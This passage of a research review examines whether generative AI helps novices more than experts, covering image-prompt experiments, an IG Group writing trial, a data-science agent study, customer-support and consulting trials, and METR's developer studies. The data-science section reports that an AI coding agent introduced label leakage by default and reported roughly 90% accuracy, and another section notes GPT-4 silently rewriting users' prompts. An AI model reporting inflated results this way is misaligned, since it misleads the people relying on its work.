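Automatic scores are useful here only if they agree with people's judgments, and for pictures they often don't. *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and AI models write image prompts, cites earlier findings that CLIP-type scores correlate poorly with human perception, particularly for complex layouts and subtle aesthetic differences. Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, had 255 people and GPT-4o rate the same 1,000 drawings by artists, non-artists and an image generator. The people rated the artists' drawings as clearly the most creative, while GPT-4o gave higher ratings overall and hardly distinguished the artists' work from the rest. GPT-4o is a different model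 from CLIP, but its ratings are a reason not to assume that an automatic score for visual creativity matches human judgment.

The copying result is therefore the stronger of the two. In the creative task, artists' images were slightly further from the original than laypeople's, but people might not find them more creative.

### What could they have done by hand?

The generator presumably narrowed the gap between artists and laypeople, since most laypeople can't paint a cubist basket of apples. But without scores for their unaided work, we can't tell by how much.

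Rondini and colleagues' study provides part of the missing comparison. They gave 27 visual artists and 26 non-artists a series of abstract shapes, and asked them to imagine pictures based on each shape and then draw one on paper in two minutes. On a combined creativity score, the artists' drawings were 0.42 points ahead of the non-artists' and 0.97 points ahead of images that a version of Stable Diffusion made from the same shapes without a human idea. When the researchers added a participant's idea to the prompt, such as "whale" or "bridge", the artists' lead over the generator fell to 0.51 points, and the generator's images were about as creative as the non-artists' drawings.

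These numbers can't be compared with the 0.03 from the prompting experiment, because the tasks and scales are different. The participants also didn't use the generator themselves, so the study doesn't measure uplift. The generator was at a disadvantage because its basic prompt asked for a monochrome children's drawing, which people would probably not find as creative as an artist's work. The study does show that artists with only six years of practice on average had a clear lead when working by hand. A proper test of whether AI closes the gap between artists and laypeople would have each participant from both groups do the same task with and without a generator, and ask people to judge all the results together.

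### Did GPT-4o match the artists?

GPT-4o, which can take pictures as input, wrote ten prompts for each of the eight pictures. The table compares its results with people's:

| GPT-4o compared with | Copying | Creative task |
|---|---|---|
| Average layperson | Better by 0.04 | Better by 0.07 |
| Average artist | No clear difference | Better by 0.05 |
| Best human results | Worse | Worse |

A journalist could truthfully report that AI beat laypeople, that it matched or beat professional artists, or that it lost to humans. The bottom row somewhat favors the humans because they made 787 attempts in total, while GPT-4o made 80. The best of a large batch tends to beat the best of a small one, even if both batches are equally good on average.

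The other rows may overstate GPT-4o's skill relative to people's. The researchers told it to act as an expert in art and prompting, and listed what to describe, including the composition, the colours and the position of the main subjects. For the creative task, they told it to use wordplay and to hide whatever the fixed phrase mentioned. It could also easily use all 30 words, whereas people had to look, think and type within two minutes. Its prompts averaged 201 characters, nearly twice as long as the humans'. People given the same instructions and more time might also have done better.

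GPT-4o's images were also more alike than the artists'. In the creative task, it usually buried the original subject under new objects and scenery, often underwater, and it used the word "vibrant" in 48 of its 80 prompts. This repetition doesn't lower an average distance score, but a client who asked for ten different ideas would notice it. Eisenmann and colleagues used only one set of instructions per task, and suggest that more varied instructions might have produced more varied images.

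None of this shows how well an artist would do with GPT-4o's help. Jahani and colleagues tested a version of DALL-E 3 in which an earlier model, GPT-4, rewrote users' prompts without telling them. The rewriting removed 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2, because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning. GPT-4 had only the user's description of the target picture, whereas GPT-4o had the picture itself. A language model can evidently write a good prompt when it is given the target, but it may make the prompt worse when it has to guess what the user wants.

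### Would artists still do better with today's tools?

Image generators have improved greatly since this experiment. In *DesignTaste* (2026), six newer models produced designs from the same briefs as award-winning works, and an AI judge scored the results. One model, ArtArk, scored slightly higher than the award winners on average, at 79.6 against 78.3 for posters. The other five scored slightly lower. An AI judge may be a poor guide to what designers would think, but these generators are clearly far more capable than one that struggles to draw a couple on a bench. Many current tools also accept pictures as input, so users can copy a picture without describing it.

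No one appears to have repeated the artists' experiment with a newer generator. Jahani and colleagues offer a simple model of what to expect. If people put in as much effort as is worth their while, the quality of the result is

quality = 1 − k ÷ (θ × s)

where θ is the capability of the generator, s is the user's skill at prompting and k is the cost of effort. Suppose that k is 0.1 and two users have skills of 0.4 and 0.8. With a generator of capability 0.5, they reach a quality of 0.50 and 0.75. With one of capability 1, they reach 0.75 and 0.875. Both do better, and the gap between them halves.

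The formula is an assumption, but the experiment matched its main prediction, as weaker users gained more from the upgrade to DALL-E 3 than stronger ones did. Prompts still mattered, since about half of the total improvement came from people writing different prompts for the better generator. The rest came from the generator itself. The experiment measured skill at prompting, and the participants were not recruited as artists, so the results only suggest that an artist's advantage would shrink in the same way.

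*AtelierEval*, which compared 24 novices, 24 skilled users and eight AI models as prompt writers for four image generators, suggests something similar. With the more advanced generators, which use a built-in language model to interpret the request, different writers' images tended to differ less in how good they looked. But the prompt writers ranked in a consistent order across all four generators, so their skill still mattered with better tools.

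The study closest to a replication suggests that expertise may now help more with matching a brief than with making an attractive image. In *Algorithmic Creativity*, Canossa, Berger and colleagues (2026) gave 25 design and technical students 30 minutes to create an image of a ruined medieval castle in the brutalist style, using the image generator Midjourney. A commercial design studio uses this brief when interviewing designers, and three of its professional artists rated the images without knowing who had made them. Students with more visual training and experience did no better on visual appeal, but their images fitted the brief better. Knowledge of AI and experience with prompting predicted neither.

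This would make sense if Midjourney can make almost any castle look impressive but the user has to notice when the castle isn't brutalist. Unlike the artists' experiment, the study used human judges and let people revise their prompts, so it comes closer to how people use these tools. But it was a small study of students who rated their own visual knowledge. The researchers also tested three kinds of knowledge against three outcomes, and nine tests would produce at least one result as strong as theirs (p = 0.009) by chance about 8% of the time.

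## What do experts do differently when AI helps with their work?

The artists and laypeople in Eisenmann and colleagues' experiment could not revise their prompts. At work, people can usually edit what an AI tool gives them, reject it or ask again, so expertise has more chances to help. In one workplace study, some technologists cut the parts of an AI draft that made it good marketing. In another, most of the data-science experts examined the AI's work more closely than novices did and finished less of the task.

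### Planning and writing an article

*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at IG Group, a British trading company that publishes articles about investing on its website. Employees planned and then wrote such articles. Of the 78 participants, 12 were web analysts, who write these articles as part of their job. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who knew the field but did not write such articles, and 40 were technologists, such as software developers and data scientists. The researchers randomly chose who could use the company's own AI tool. IG executives graded the plans and articles from 1 to 5.

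The average grades below come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) and Rand's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (2026).

| | Planning without AI | Planning with AI | Writing with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers (web analysts) | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

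Without AI, the writers' plans scored about 0.8 points higher than the other groups', so they were experts by performance as well as by job title. With AI, that lead disappeared because the marketers gained 1.14 points and the technologists 1.03, while the writers gained only 0.30.

The results for writing the article were different. Marketers with AI almost matched writers with AI, but technologists with AI scored about half a point lower than both. AI doesn't seem to have improved the technologists' articles. Rand gives their average with AI as 3.42, while Harvard Business Review gives 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without it. One of the two sources has probably mixed up the conditions, but a difference of 0.04 is negligible either way.

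Averaged over all the participants, AI cut planning time from 63 minutes to 23 and writing time from 87 minutes to 22. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, they could produce an article of the same quality in about a quarter of the time.

The near tie between marketers and writers is weaker evidence than it looks because, if half of the 12 writers had AI, their average of 3.96 comes from six people. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, call the three groups' plans with AI "statistically indistinguishable", but with so few writers, a real difference could easily go undetected. The evidence for the technologists' lower writing scores is stronger because they also scored below the marketers, a larger group.

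### Why did the technologists fall short?

Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the results by "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's own field is from the task. Rand compares it to music, where someone who plays one woodwind instrument can pick up another more easily than a violin. The marketers shared the writers' understanding of how to attract customers, but the technologists did not. In interviews, the technologists said they approached the article much like technical documentation.

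According to Candelon and Bojinov, technologists editing the AI's draft took out marketing language, made articles too short to rank well in search engines, and cut the lines that invite readers to act. One data scientist, who was unsure what the AI's catchy openings were for, said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Many others pasted in what the AI suggested.

The marketers hadn't written such articles either, but Olga Pirog, who used to run data and AI at IG, told Harvard Business Review that they knew what good content looked like and that AI supplied the hands-on skill they lacked. Their results suggest that people can judge work in a field without much practice at producing it, and that this judgment becomes more useful when AI produces the work.

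Planning an article requires less judgment of this kind. The plan is a set of headings, keywords and main points that follows a template, so a novice can tell whether the AI's version is reasonable. Writing the article involves hundreds of small choices about tone and emphasis, which require knowing what the article is for.

It is less clear whether the technologists failed to improve the AI's draft or made it worse. Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, told Charter, a publication about work, that people who don't understand an area are "just performing at the baseline of the model". That fits the technologists who pasted in the AI's text unchanged, but the ones who cut the useful parts should have ended up below that baseline.

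If most of the technologists pasted in the AI's draft, that draft was worth about 3.4, and the marketers' editing added about half a point. If the technologists' edits made the draft worse, it was worth more than 3.4, and the marketers may have reached 3.92 largely by leaving a good draft alone. A grade for the unedited draft would show which explanation is right, but none of the four articles about the experiment gives one.

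The experiment dates from 2024, and models write much better now. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limit to shift as AI improves. If the technologists mostly pasted in the AI's drafts, a better model would raise their grades automatically. If they mostly made good drafts worse, a better model would help only to the extent that they left its work alone.

The grades also depend on what IG's executives want from an article. One technologist cut large parts of the AI's text because he preferred "clear and direct" articles, and some readers may agree with him. The executives' grades don't measure whether customers liked the writers' articles better.

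### A prediction task with the answers missing

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed people's work more closely. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company do a data-science task with GitHub Copilot (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), an AI agent that can write and run code by itself. The participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers recorded their screens and everything they asked the agent to do.

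The participants were five data scientists, five software engineers, five product managers and five designers. Ma and colleagues sorted them into experts and novices using a survey about their data-science skills instead of their job titles. Eight were experts (all five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer) and 12 were novices.

The task was to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants had 30 minutes to produce a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The company had previously used the task to test job applicants, who had several days and no AI. The data included each employee's weekly hours in meetings and on email, but not who had left. The instructions pointed this out and said dealing with the gap was part of the task.

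To train a model, participants had to invent a stand-in for the missing column, which data scientists call a label. It is easy to make the model worthless at this step through label leakage, which means that the information the model uses to make predictions already contains the answer. In an invented example, an analyst has data on four employees and counts anyone who works more than 10 evening hours a week as having left. The analyst then trains a model to predict who leaves, using evening hours as an input.

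| Employee | Evening hours a week | Label from the analyst's rule | Model's prediction | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| Ben | 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| Cal | 5 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |
| Dee | 12 | Left | Left | Left |

The model matches all four invented labels but only two of the four real outcomes, which is no better than chance. It has only reproduced the analyst's rule. Testing it on employees who weren't in the training data would not expose the problem, because their labels would come from the same rule.

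An analyst can avoid the circularity by keeping evening hours out of the model, or by using data from earlier weeks to predict a label based on later ones. The label is still made up, so the analyst should note in the notebook that the model's accuracy doesn't measure how well it predicts real departures. When Ma and colleagues gave the agent the whole task in a single prompt, it introduced label leakage by default and reported an accuracy of about 90% or higher.

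### Finished, valid or understood?

Ma and colleagues scored each notebook for completeness and validity. Completeness meant containing the four things the instructions asked for: a recommended method with reasons, working code, example results, and a discussion of what it would take to use the model in practice. Validity meant that the participant had dealt honestly with the missing label, built a sensible stand-in label, avoided leakage and tested the model properly. To measure understanding, the researchers also asked participants about their own work, such as what their stand-in label was made of, and scored the answers.

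The novices' notebooks were about 15 percentage points more complete than the experts'. Half of the novices had fully working code with example results, compared with two of the eight experts. The experts scored slightly higher on validity (59% vs. 50%) and much higher on understanding (51% vs. 22%).

The experts' scores for understanding varied widely, which the average doesn't show. Some experts had the highest scores in the study, but three of the eight scored zero. No novice scored above 60%. Three experts and five novices could not say whether the data recorded who had left, although the instructions stated that it didn't.

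With so few people, chance could explain even the largest of these differences. The 29-point gap in understanding has a standard error (the typical size of the error from sampling) of roughly 17 points, based on the spread of scores in each group. Researchers usually want a difference to be at least twice its standard error before they rule out chance. The nine-point gap in validity comes from only 17 notebooks.

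Expertise gave little protection against label leakage. Four of the six experts who trained a model had leakage in it, as did seven of the nine novices, and none of these 11 people noticed. Only two participants noticed the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were data scientists.

### How did the experts work?

Ma and colleagues also classified how each person planned the work, carried it out and reviewed it. The table shows the main contrasts. It leaves out people who mostly asked the agent questions and one person who refused to build anything.

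| What people did | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Planning:* pasted in the instructions | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| *Planning:* explored the data and broke the task into parts | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |
| *Building:* left the decisions to the agent | 13 | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| *Building:* steered the method themselves | 6 | 5 | 27% | 62% |
| *Reviewing:* skimmed the result | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
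| *Reviewing:* challenged the result and gave directions | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

People tended to work the same way each time. Five of the eight experts directed the method themselves. The other three pasted in the instructions, let the agent work and skimmed the output, as many novices did. One of these three experts, a data scientist who told the researchers "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," handed the work to three subagents (helper programs that the main agent runs) and ran out of time before reviewing the result.

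People's level of involvement predicted their understanding better than their expertise did. Ma and colleagues rated involvement in each session on a five-point scale, from leaving everything to the agent to full human involvement. The ratings correlated with understanding at 0.73 and with completeness at −0.59, and both results are unlikely to be due to chance. The correlations don't prove that closer involvement improved understanding, because people who already understood the task may have found it easier to get involved.

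Staying involved did not make up for missing knowledge. One designer spent the session asking the agent good questions, including how to treat employees who might leave after the data ended, but built almost nothing and couldn't recall the details of the answers. Another read through the agent's work but said, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". The resulting notebook scored 38% for validity.

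The novices also tended to overestimate how involved they would be. Before the session, participants rated themselves on the same five-point scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Among the experts, three were less involved than they had said and five were more involved. The comparison is imperfect because participants were describing their usual work, and the session task was unusual.

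Some of the experts' caution may have been habit. One of the product managers, who wanted to plot the data before trusting the agent's analysis, called this approach "kind of old school". But a data scientist who also worked closely with the agent said they now read only its summaries in daily work and start more manually when a dataset is unfamiliar. This seems to be a sensible decision about when to check rather than a habit.

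It is hard to say how much the checking improved the work. People who explored the data first scored 14 points higher on validity than people who pasted in the instructions. But a notebook with no trained model could not lose marks for leakage, because Ma and colleagues scored only the items that applied. The careful participants often didn't get as far, so some of them may have scored well partly because they never reached the step where most people went wrong.

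### Why can finished work hide expertise?

An agent can make a notebook look finished with almost no help, so a finished notebook doesn't show that the user understood the work. One designer sent the agent only two prompts. The first gave it the full instructions and asked it to plan the task, and the second asked whether the result met all the requirements. The notebook scored 100% for completeness, but the designer scored zero for understanding. An expert data scientist scored 100% for understanding with a notebook that was 12.5% complete.

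Leakage makes this worse because it raises the reported accuracy and so looks like success, while most coding mistakes cause an error message or a strange result. A person needs some experience to find a very accurate model suspicious. Even the AI model that helped grade the notebooks sometimes missed leakage, and the human graders had to correct it.

People also miss mistakes when they are looking for them. After the main task, Ma and colleagues asked participants to review, without AI, a different analysis with eight planted flaws. The analysis was about who used a software feature, and 14 of the 20 participants objected that it left out the people who didn't use it. Nobody noticed that the code failed to do what the text claimed, or that the write-up never mentioned the analysis's main finding, which was that use of the feature was almost unrelated to how people worked together. Readers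 could spot these two flaws only by checking the text against the code or the numbers, and they have little reason to do that when the text is well written.

Asking people how well they did isn't a reliable way to measure their performance. Participants who trusted AI more at the start tended to be more confident in their notebooks at the end (correlation 0.68), but their notebooks were no better.

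So whether the experts did better with AI in this study depends partly on whether understanding counts as a good result. Understanding mattered here because the prototype was meant to help a company decide whether to assign engineers to the project. It would matter little if the only goal were a quick demonstration. A manager who saw 90% accuracy might well have said yes, and someone who knew where the labels came from could have warned that manager. Several participants also said that code they hadn't followed as it was being written would be hard to fix later.

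The IG executives could see that the technologists' articles fell short because they knew what the articles were for and graded them on that. If they had checked only for a headline, an introduction and the right keywords, the technologists might have scored as well as anyone else.

### Too little time and a blurred measure

The 30-minute limit probably lowered the experts' completeness scores most, because exploring the data takes time at the start and may help only later. With a full day, the careful experts might have finished better models than anyone else. But the novices or the agent might also have used the extra time to find the novices' mistakes. Ma and colleagues suggest a follow-up in which people continue the task after the session and then defend their work to the people who would use it.

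The study can't show how much either group gained from AI, because everyone had the agent. Ma and colleagues describe their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, which is reasonable given that they studied 20 people from one company doing one task.

The measure of expertise is a more basic problem. Participants rated themselves in seven areas of data science, such as statistics and visualisation, by giving their years of experience, their confidence, how often they used the skill and how often they used AI for it. Markers like years of experience and confidence barely predicted accuracy among the life scientists in Burgman and colleagues' workshops.

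Another problem is that the question about AI accounts for seven of the 28 items in the score, so someone who does data science with AI every day counts as more expert than an equally skilled person who never uses AI for it. The question meant to cover work without AI doesn't fully correct for this, because it measured only how often people used each skill. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), a summary of an academic workshop, distinguishes expertise in a domain from expertise with AI, which this score mixes together.

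The overlap between domain expertise and AI experience could distort the results in either direction. If practice with AI helps people steer an agent, some of that benefit has been attributed to domain expertise. If frequent users habitually accept whatever the agent produces, this may have lowered the experts' average. A short data-science test without AI and a separate measure of AI experience would have made it possible to separate the two effects.

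## Why do novices gain most in some studies and experts in others?

At IG Group, the people who didn't write articles for a living gained most from AI when planning an article, but the technologists among them seem to have gained nothing when writing one. In larger trials, weaker workers gained most in customer support, professional writing and consulting, but weaker small-business owners in Kenya lost money. Most of these trials compared better and worse workers in the same occupation, so "weaker" usually means weaker than one's colleagues, not untrained.

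### Who gained in each trial?

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. The agents, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses by text chat. An AI tool built on the language model GPT-3 followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had just received it with agents who were still waiting. The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Agents with the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

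In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) asked 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, to write two short work documents, such as a press release or a delicate email. Everyone wrote the first without AI. A random half could use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for the second. Access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised the average grade by 18%.

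In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group in an experiment using the spring 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants did 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe. Their work scored about 5.8 out of 10 with AI, compared with 4.4 without it. The other consultants got a problem the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong.

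The models in all three trials are long out of date. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran a newer trial in Argentina in late 2025, with GPT-4.1. They gave 1,174 adults a report and an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, and asked them to work out what had gone wrong and propose a solution. They compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or similar qualification with people who had less education. They designed the task to need no specialist knowledge, so the trial tests the value of education in general rather than expertise in a field.

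The exception is *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), in which Otis, Clarke and colleagues recruited 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya and randomly chose who would get advice from an AI business assistant running GPT-4. Their businesses ranged from farms and restaurants to clothing shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenues or profits.

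| Trial | Weaker or less educated people | Stronger or more educated people |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support (problems solved per hour) | +36% (bottom fifth) | No significant change (top fifth) |
| Professional writing (grades out of 7) | +1 to 2 points, about 10 minutes saved | Same grade, about 10 minutes saved |
| Consulting, shoe tasks (quality) | +31% (bottom half) | +11% (top half) |
| Business email in Argentina (overall score) | +1.24 standard deviations | +0.83 standard deviations |
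| Kenyan businesses (revenues and profits) | Nearly 10% worse | Possibly over 15% better |

The consulting percentages come from a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Cruces and colleagues quote larger percentages for the same experiment, 43% and 17%, from an earlier version of the paper. In the published paper on the Kenyan trial, the evidence that the assistant affected the two groups differently is stronger than the evidence that it helped the stronger group.

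A 2024 paper on materials scientists, "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation", is unreliable, though people often cite it as evidence that AI helps the best scientists most. MIT, where the author had been a PhD student, said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the paper withdrawn. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote, added that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT cited privacy rules for not publishing the results of its review, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. Discounting the paper removes what looked like some of the best evidence that top scientists gain most from AI, but it doesn't show that they gain least.

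Even without that paper, there is some evidence besides the Kenyan trial that more able people can gain more. Cruces and colleagues cite a university debating competition where more able participants benefited more from AI. For programmers, they cite conflicting results. Less experienced developers gained more in three field experiments with 4,867 developers, but an analysis of data on more than 160,000 developers found the gains concentrated among experienced ones.

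### The programmers who were slower with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of experts using AI, and it included no novices. The researchers recruited 16 developers for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

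The researchers measured the effect of AI as a change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so one that would take an hour without it took about 71 minutes. The developers had expected AI to make their tasks 24% shorter, and after the study they still thought it had made them 20% shorter. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

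The simple averages show a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take. Adjusting for this reduces the estimate to 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown may have been small.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they presumably used it when they would have been faster without it. They already knew their projects very well. The projects were large and complex, averaging over a million lines of code. The AI was unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that people pick up over years on a project.

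In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero.

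METR called these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

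METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR believes that developers in early 2026 were getting more help from AI than a year earlier, but it considers the new data very weak evidence of how much more.

Neither study had a novice group, so they can't show that AI helps experts less than novices. A newcomer using AI on the same tasks might have saved days or never finished. The closest evidence is that developers in the first study slowed down more on tasks they were more familiar with. This suggests AI is less useful to people who already know what to do, but Becker and colleagues warn that their study was too small for firm conclusions about subsets of tasks.

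### Did the best workers have room to improve?

Stronger workers may gain less because of a ceiling effect, where people near the top of a scale have little room to show improvement. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, people with high first grades got about the same grades with ChatGPT but finished about ten minutes sooner. If the experiment had recorded only grades, ChatGPT would have seemed not to help good writers.

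In the other trials, the scales left plenty of room for higher scores. The consultants with AI averaged less than 6 out of 10. Among the people with AI in Argentina, only about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored at or near the top. The number of customer support problems solved per hour has no set maximum, although there must be a practical limit to how fast anyone can work.

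A ceiling also can't explain why some of the best workers got worse. Once they had the tool, the top fifth of support agents solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations distracted these agents or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of thinking of a better one. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the work of top agents. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law exams in which AI greatly helped the weakest students but lowered the scores of the strongest.

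In the writing experiment, the quality of ChatGPT's writing was probably the main limit on how well its users did. Most of them handed in its text with few or no changes. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and more time spent editing didn't lead to better grades. ChatGPT's unedited output scored as well as its users' work.

When everyone submits the same model's work, the people who would have done worst alone necessarily gain the most. Stronger writers may be able to improve the draft, but their skill doesn't affect the grade unless they use it.

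### How much of the pattern is luck?

Some weak performers would have improved even without AI. Researchers often sort people by an earlier score, and some people with low scores were having a bad day. They are likely to score higher next time, while people who had a lucky day are likely to score lower. This effect, called regression to the mean, can make a tool that helps everyone equally appear to help weak performers most.

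The consulting result is vulnerable to this problem. The 31% and 11% seem to compare the scores of consultants who used AI on the shoe tasks with their own scores on an earlier warm-up task, which they did without it. Among all the consultants who did the shoe tasks, a one-point lead on the warm-up predicted a lead of only about 0.17 points on those tasks. Two thirds of them had AI by then, which may have narrowed the differences, but the warm-up may also have been a poor measure of lasting skill. A better test would compare consultants with AI to consultants without it who had done equally well on the warm-up.

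Noy and Zhang made that kind of comparison. The correlation between first and second grades was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT and 0.14 among people with access to it. Luck affected both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill over three months, which reduces the effect of a single lucky or unlucky month. They also checked for regression to the mean, which would have lowered the best agents' results and raised the worst agents' after the tool arrived, and found that productivity rose at every skill level. Regression to the mean may exaggerate the consulting result, but it doesn't explain the overall pattern.

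### Does AI pass on what the best workers know?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the support tool spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, giving extra weight to those of top performers, so its suggestions could show a new agent how a good one would calm an angry customer or diagnose a fault. The best agents would learn little from a tool trained on the conversations of people like them.

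Two findings fit this explanation. After the tool arrived, less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. Agents who followed its suggestions most closely in the first month improved by close to 25%, compared with 10% for those who followed them least. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that following the suggestions caused the larger gain.

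The strongest evidence that some agents learned from the tool's suggestions, and weren't just copying them, comes from outages. Agents who had used the tool for a few months still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the tool closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored it. Outages were rare, though, so the estimates are imprecise, and the chats during them may have been unusual.

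The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening chats about them by around 14%. The reduction was about 10% for the most common problems, such as payroll and account access, which agents already knew how to handle. It was 11% for the rarest problems, perhaps because the tool had fewer past conversations about them to learn from.

This explanation applies less directly to the other trials, because nobody had trained ChatGPT on the best work of the people in the writing experiment, or GPT-4 on the work of the consultancy's top performers. General models have still learned from a lot of competent writing, so they can supply skills that weaker workers lack. They are less likely to have learned what the best people at a particular company do differently.

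The support trial also tests whether habit keeps experienced people from using AI well. At first, agents with more than a year in the job followed 30% of the tool's suggestions, compared with 37% among those with less than three months, but the difference disappeared within five months. Following more suggestions wasn't necessarily an improvement, because the most skilled agents came to do so too, even though the tool slightly lowered the quality of their work.

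### What happens when the model is wrong?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues use "jagged technological frontier" to describe how AI can do well on one task and badly on another that seems just as hard to people. In the problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. Details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer, although the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything the consultants needed.

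Without AI, 84% of the consultants chose the right brand. With AI, 71% did, but only 60% of those who also got an introduction to writing prompts chose correctly. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the AI users' recommendations more coherent, even when the recommendations were wrong.

All of these people were professionals doing a familiar kind of task, so their training didn't fully protect them from the AI's mistakes. Consultants who had got a similar warm-up problem right were about 11 percentage points more likely to get this one right. However, that figure combines people with and without AI, so it doesn't show that better consultants were better at resisting those mistakes.

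The consultants and METR's programmers responded differently to poor AI output. Consultants given AI without prompting advice averaged 31 minutes, against 38 for those without AI, but made more mistakes. The programmers rejected most of the AI's suggestions, often had to clean up those they accepted, and took longer than without it. Becker and colleagues found that the quality of the programmers' finished work was similar with and without AI. An expert who catches a model's mistakes may therefore still lose time by using it.

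These results explain why AI can make people worse at some tasks, but not why it should hurt weak performers more than strong ones. They are also quite old. A current model might well notice the detail in the interviews, and then people who trust the AI would do better on the same task.

### Who can tell good advice from bad?

The Kenyan trial comes closest to explaining why the same tool might help strong performers and harm weak ones. The two groups of entrepreneurs asked the assistant similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues concluded that their results differed because they chose to follow different parts of that advice.

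Suppose the assistant gives every shopkeeper ten suggestions, five that would each raise monthly profits by $10 and five that would each lower them by $10. A shopkeeper who follows four good suggestions and one bad one gains $30 a month. Another who follows one good suggestion and four bad ones loses $30 a month. Averaged across the two shopkeepers, the assistant has no effect on profits.

In their later article, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), Otis and colleagues say that the weaker entrepreneurs followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. That is plausible, but they may have followed different advice for other reasons. An entrepreneur with little cash may be unable to carry out the best suggestions, and one whose business is failing may be more willing to try something risky. The trial also sorted people by how well their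 businesses were doing, which depends partly on things like location and local competition, so the weaker group weren't necessarily worse at running a business.

Selecting good advice is much easier in customer support than in running a business. A support agent has to judge only a sentence or two and can see within minutes how the customer responds. An entrepreneur may wait months to find out whether a new price was a mistake, and by then other things will have changed too. The support tool also made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Skilled and less skilled agents followed about the same share of its suggestions, but the less skilled agents gained more.

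Judgement therefore seems to matter most when the advice varies in quality and people can't quickly check whether it works. That would also explain why IG's technologists did well at planning articles and badly at editing them. But the explanation depends heavily on one trial in Kenya. Nobody appears to have tested it directly by giving experts and novices the same mix of good and bad AI advice in several fields.

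### Do time limits favour novices?

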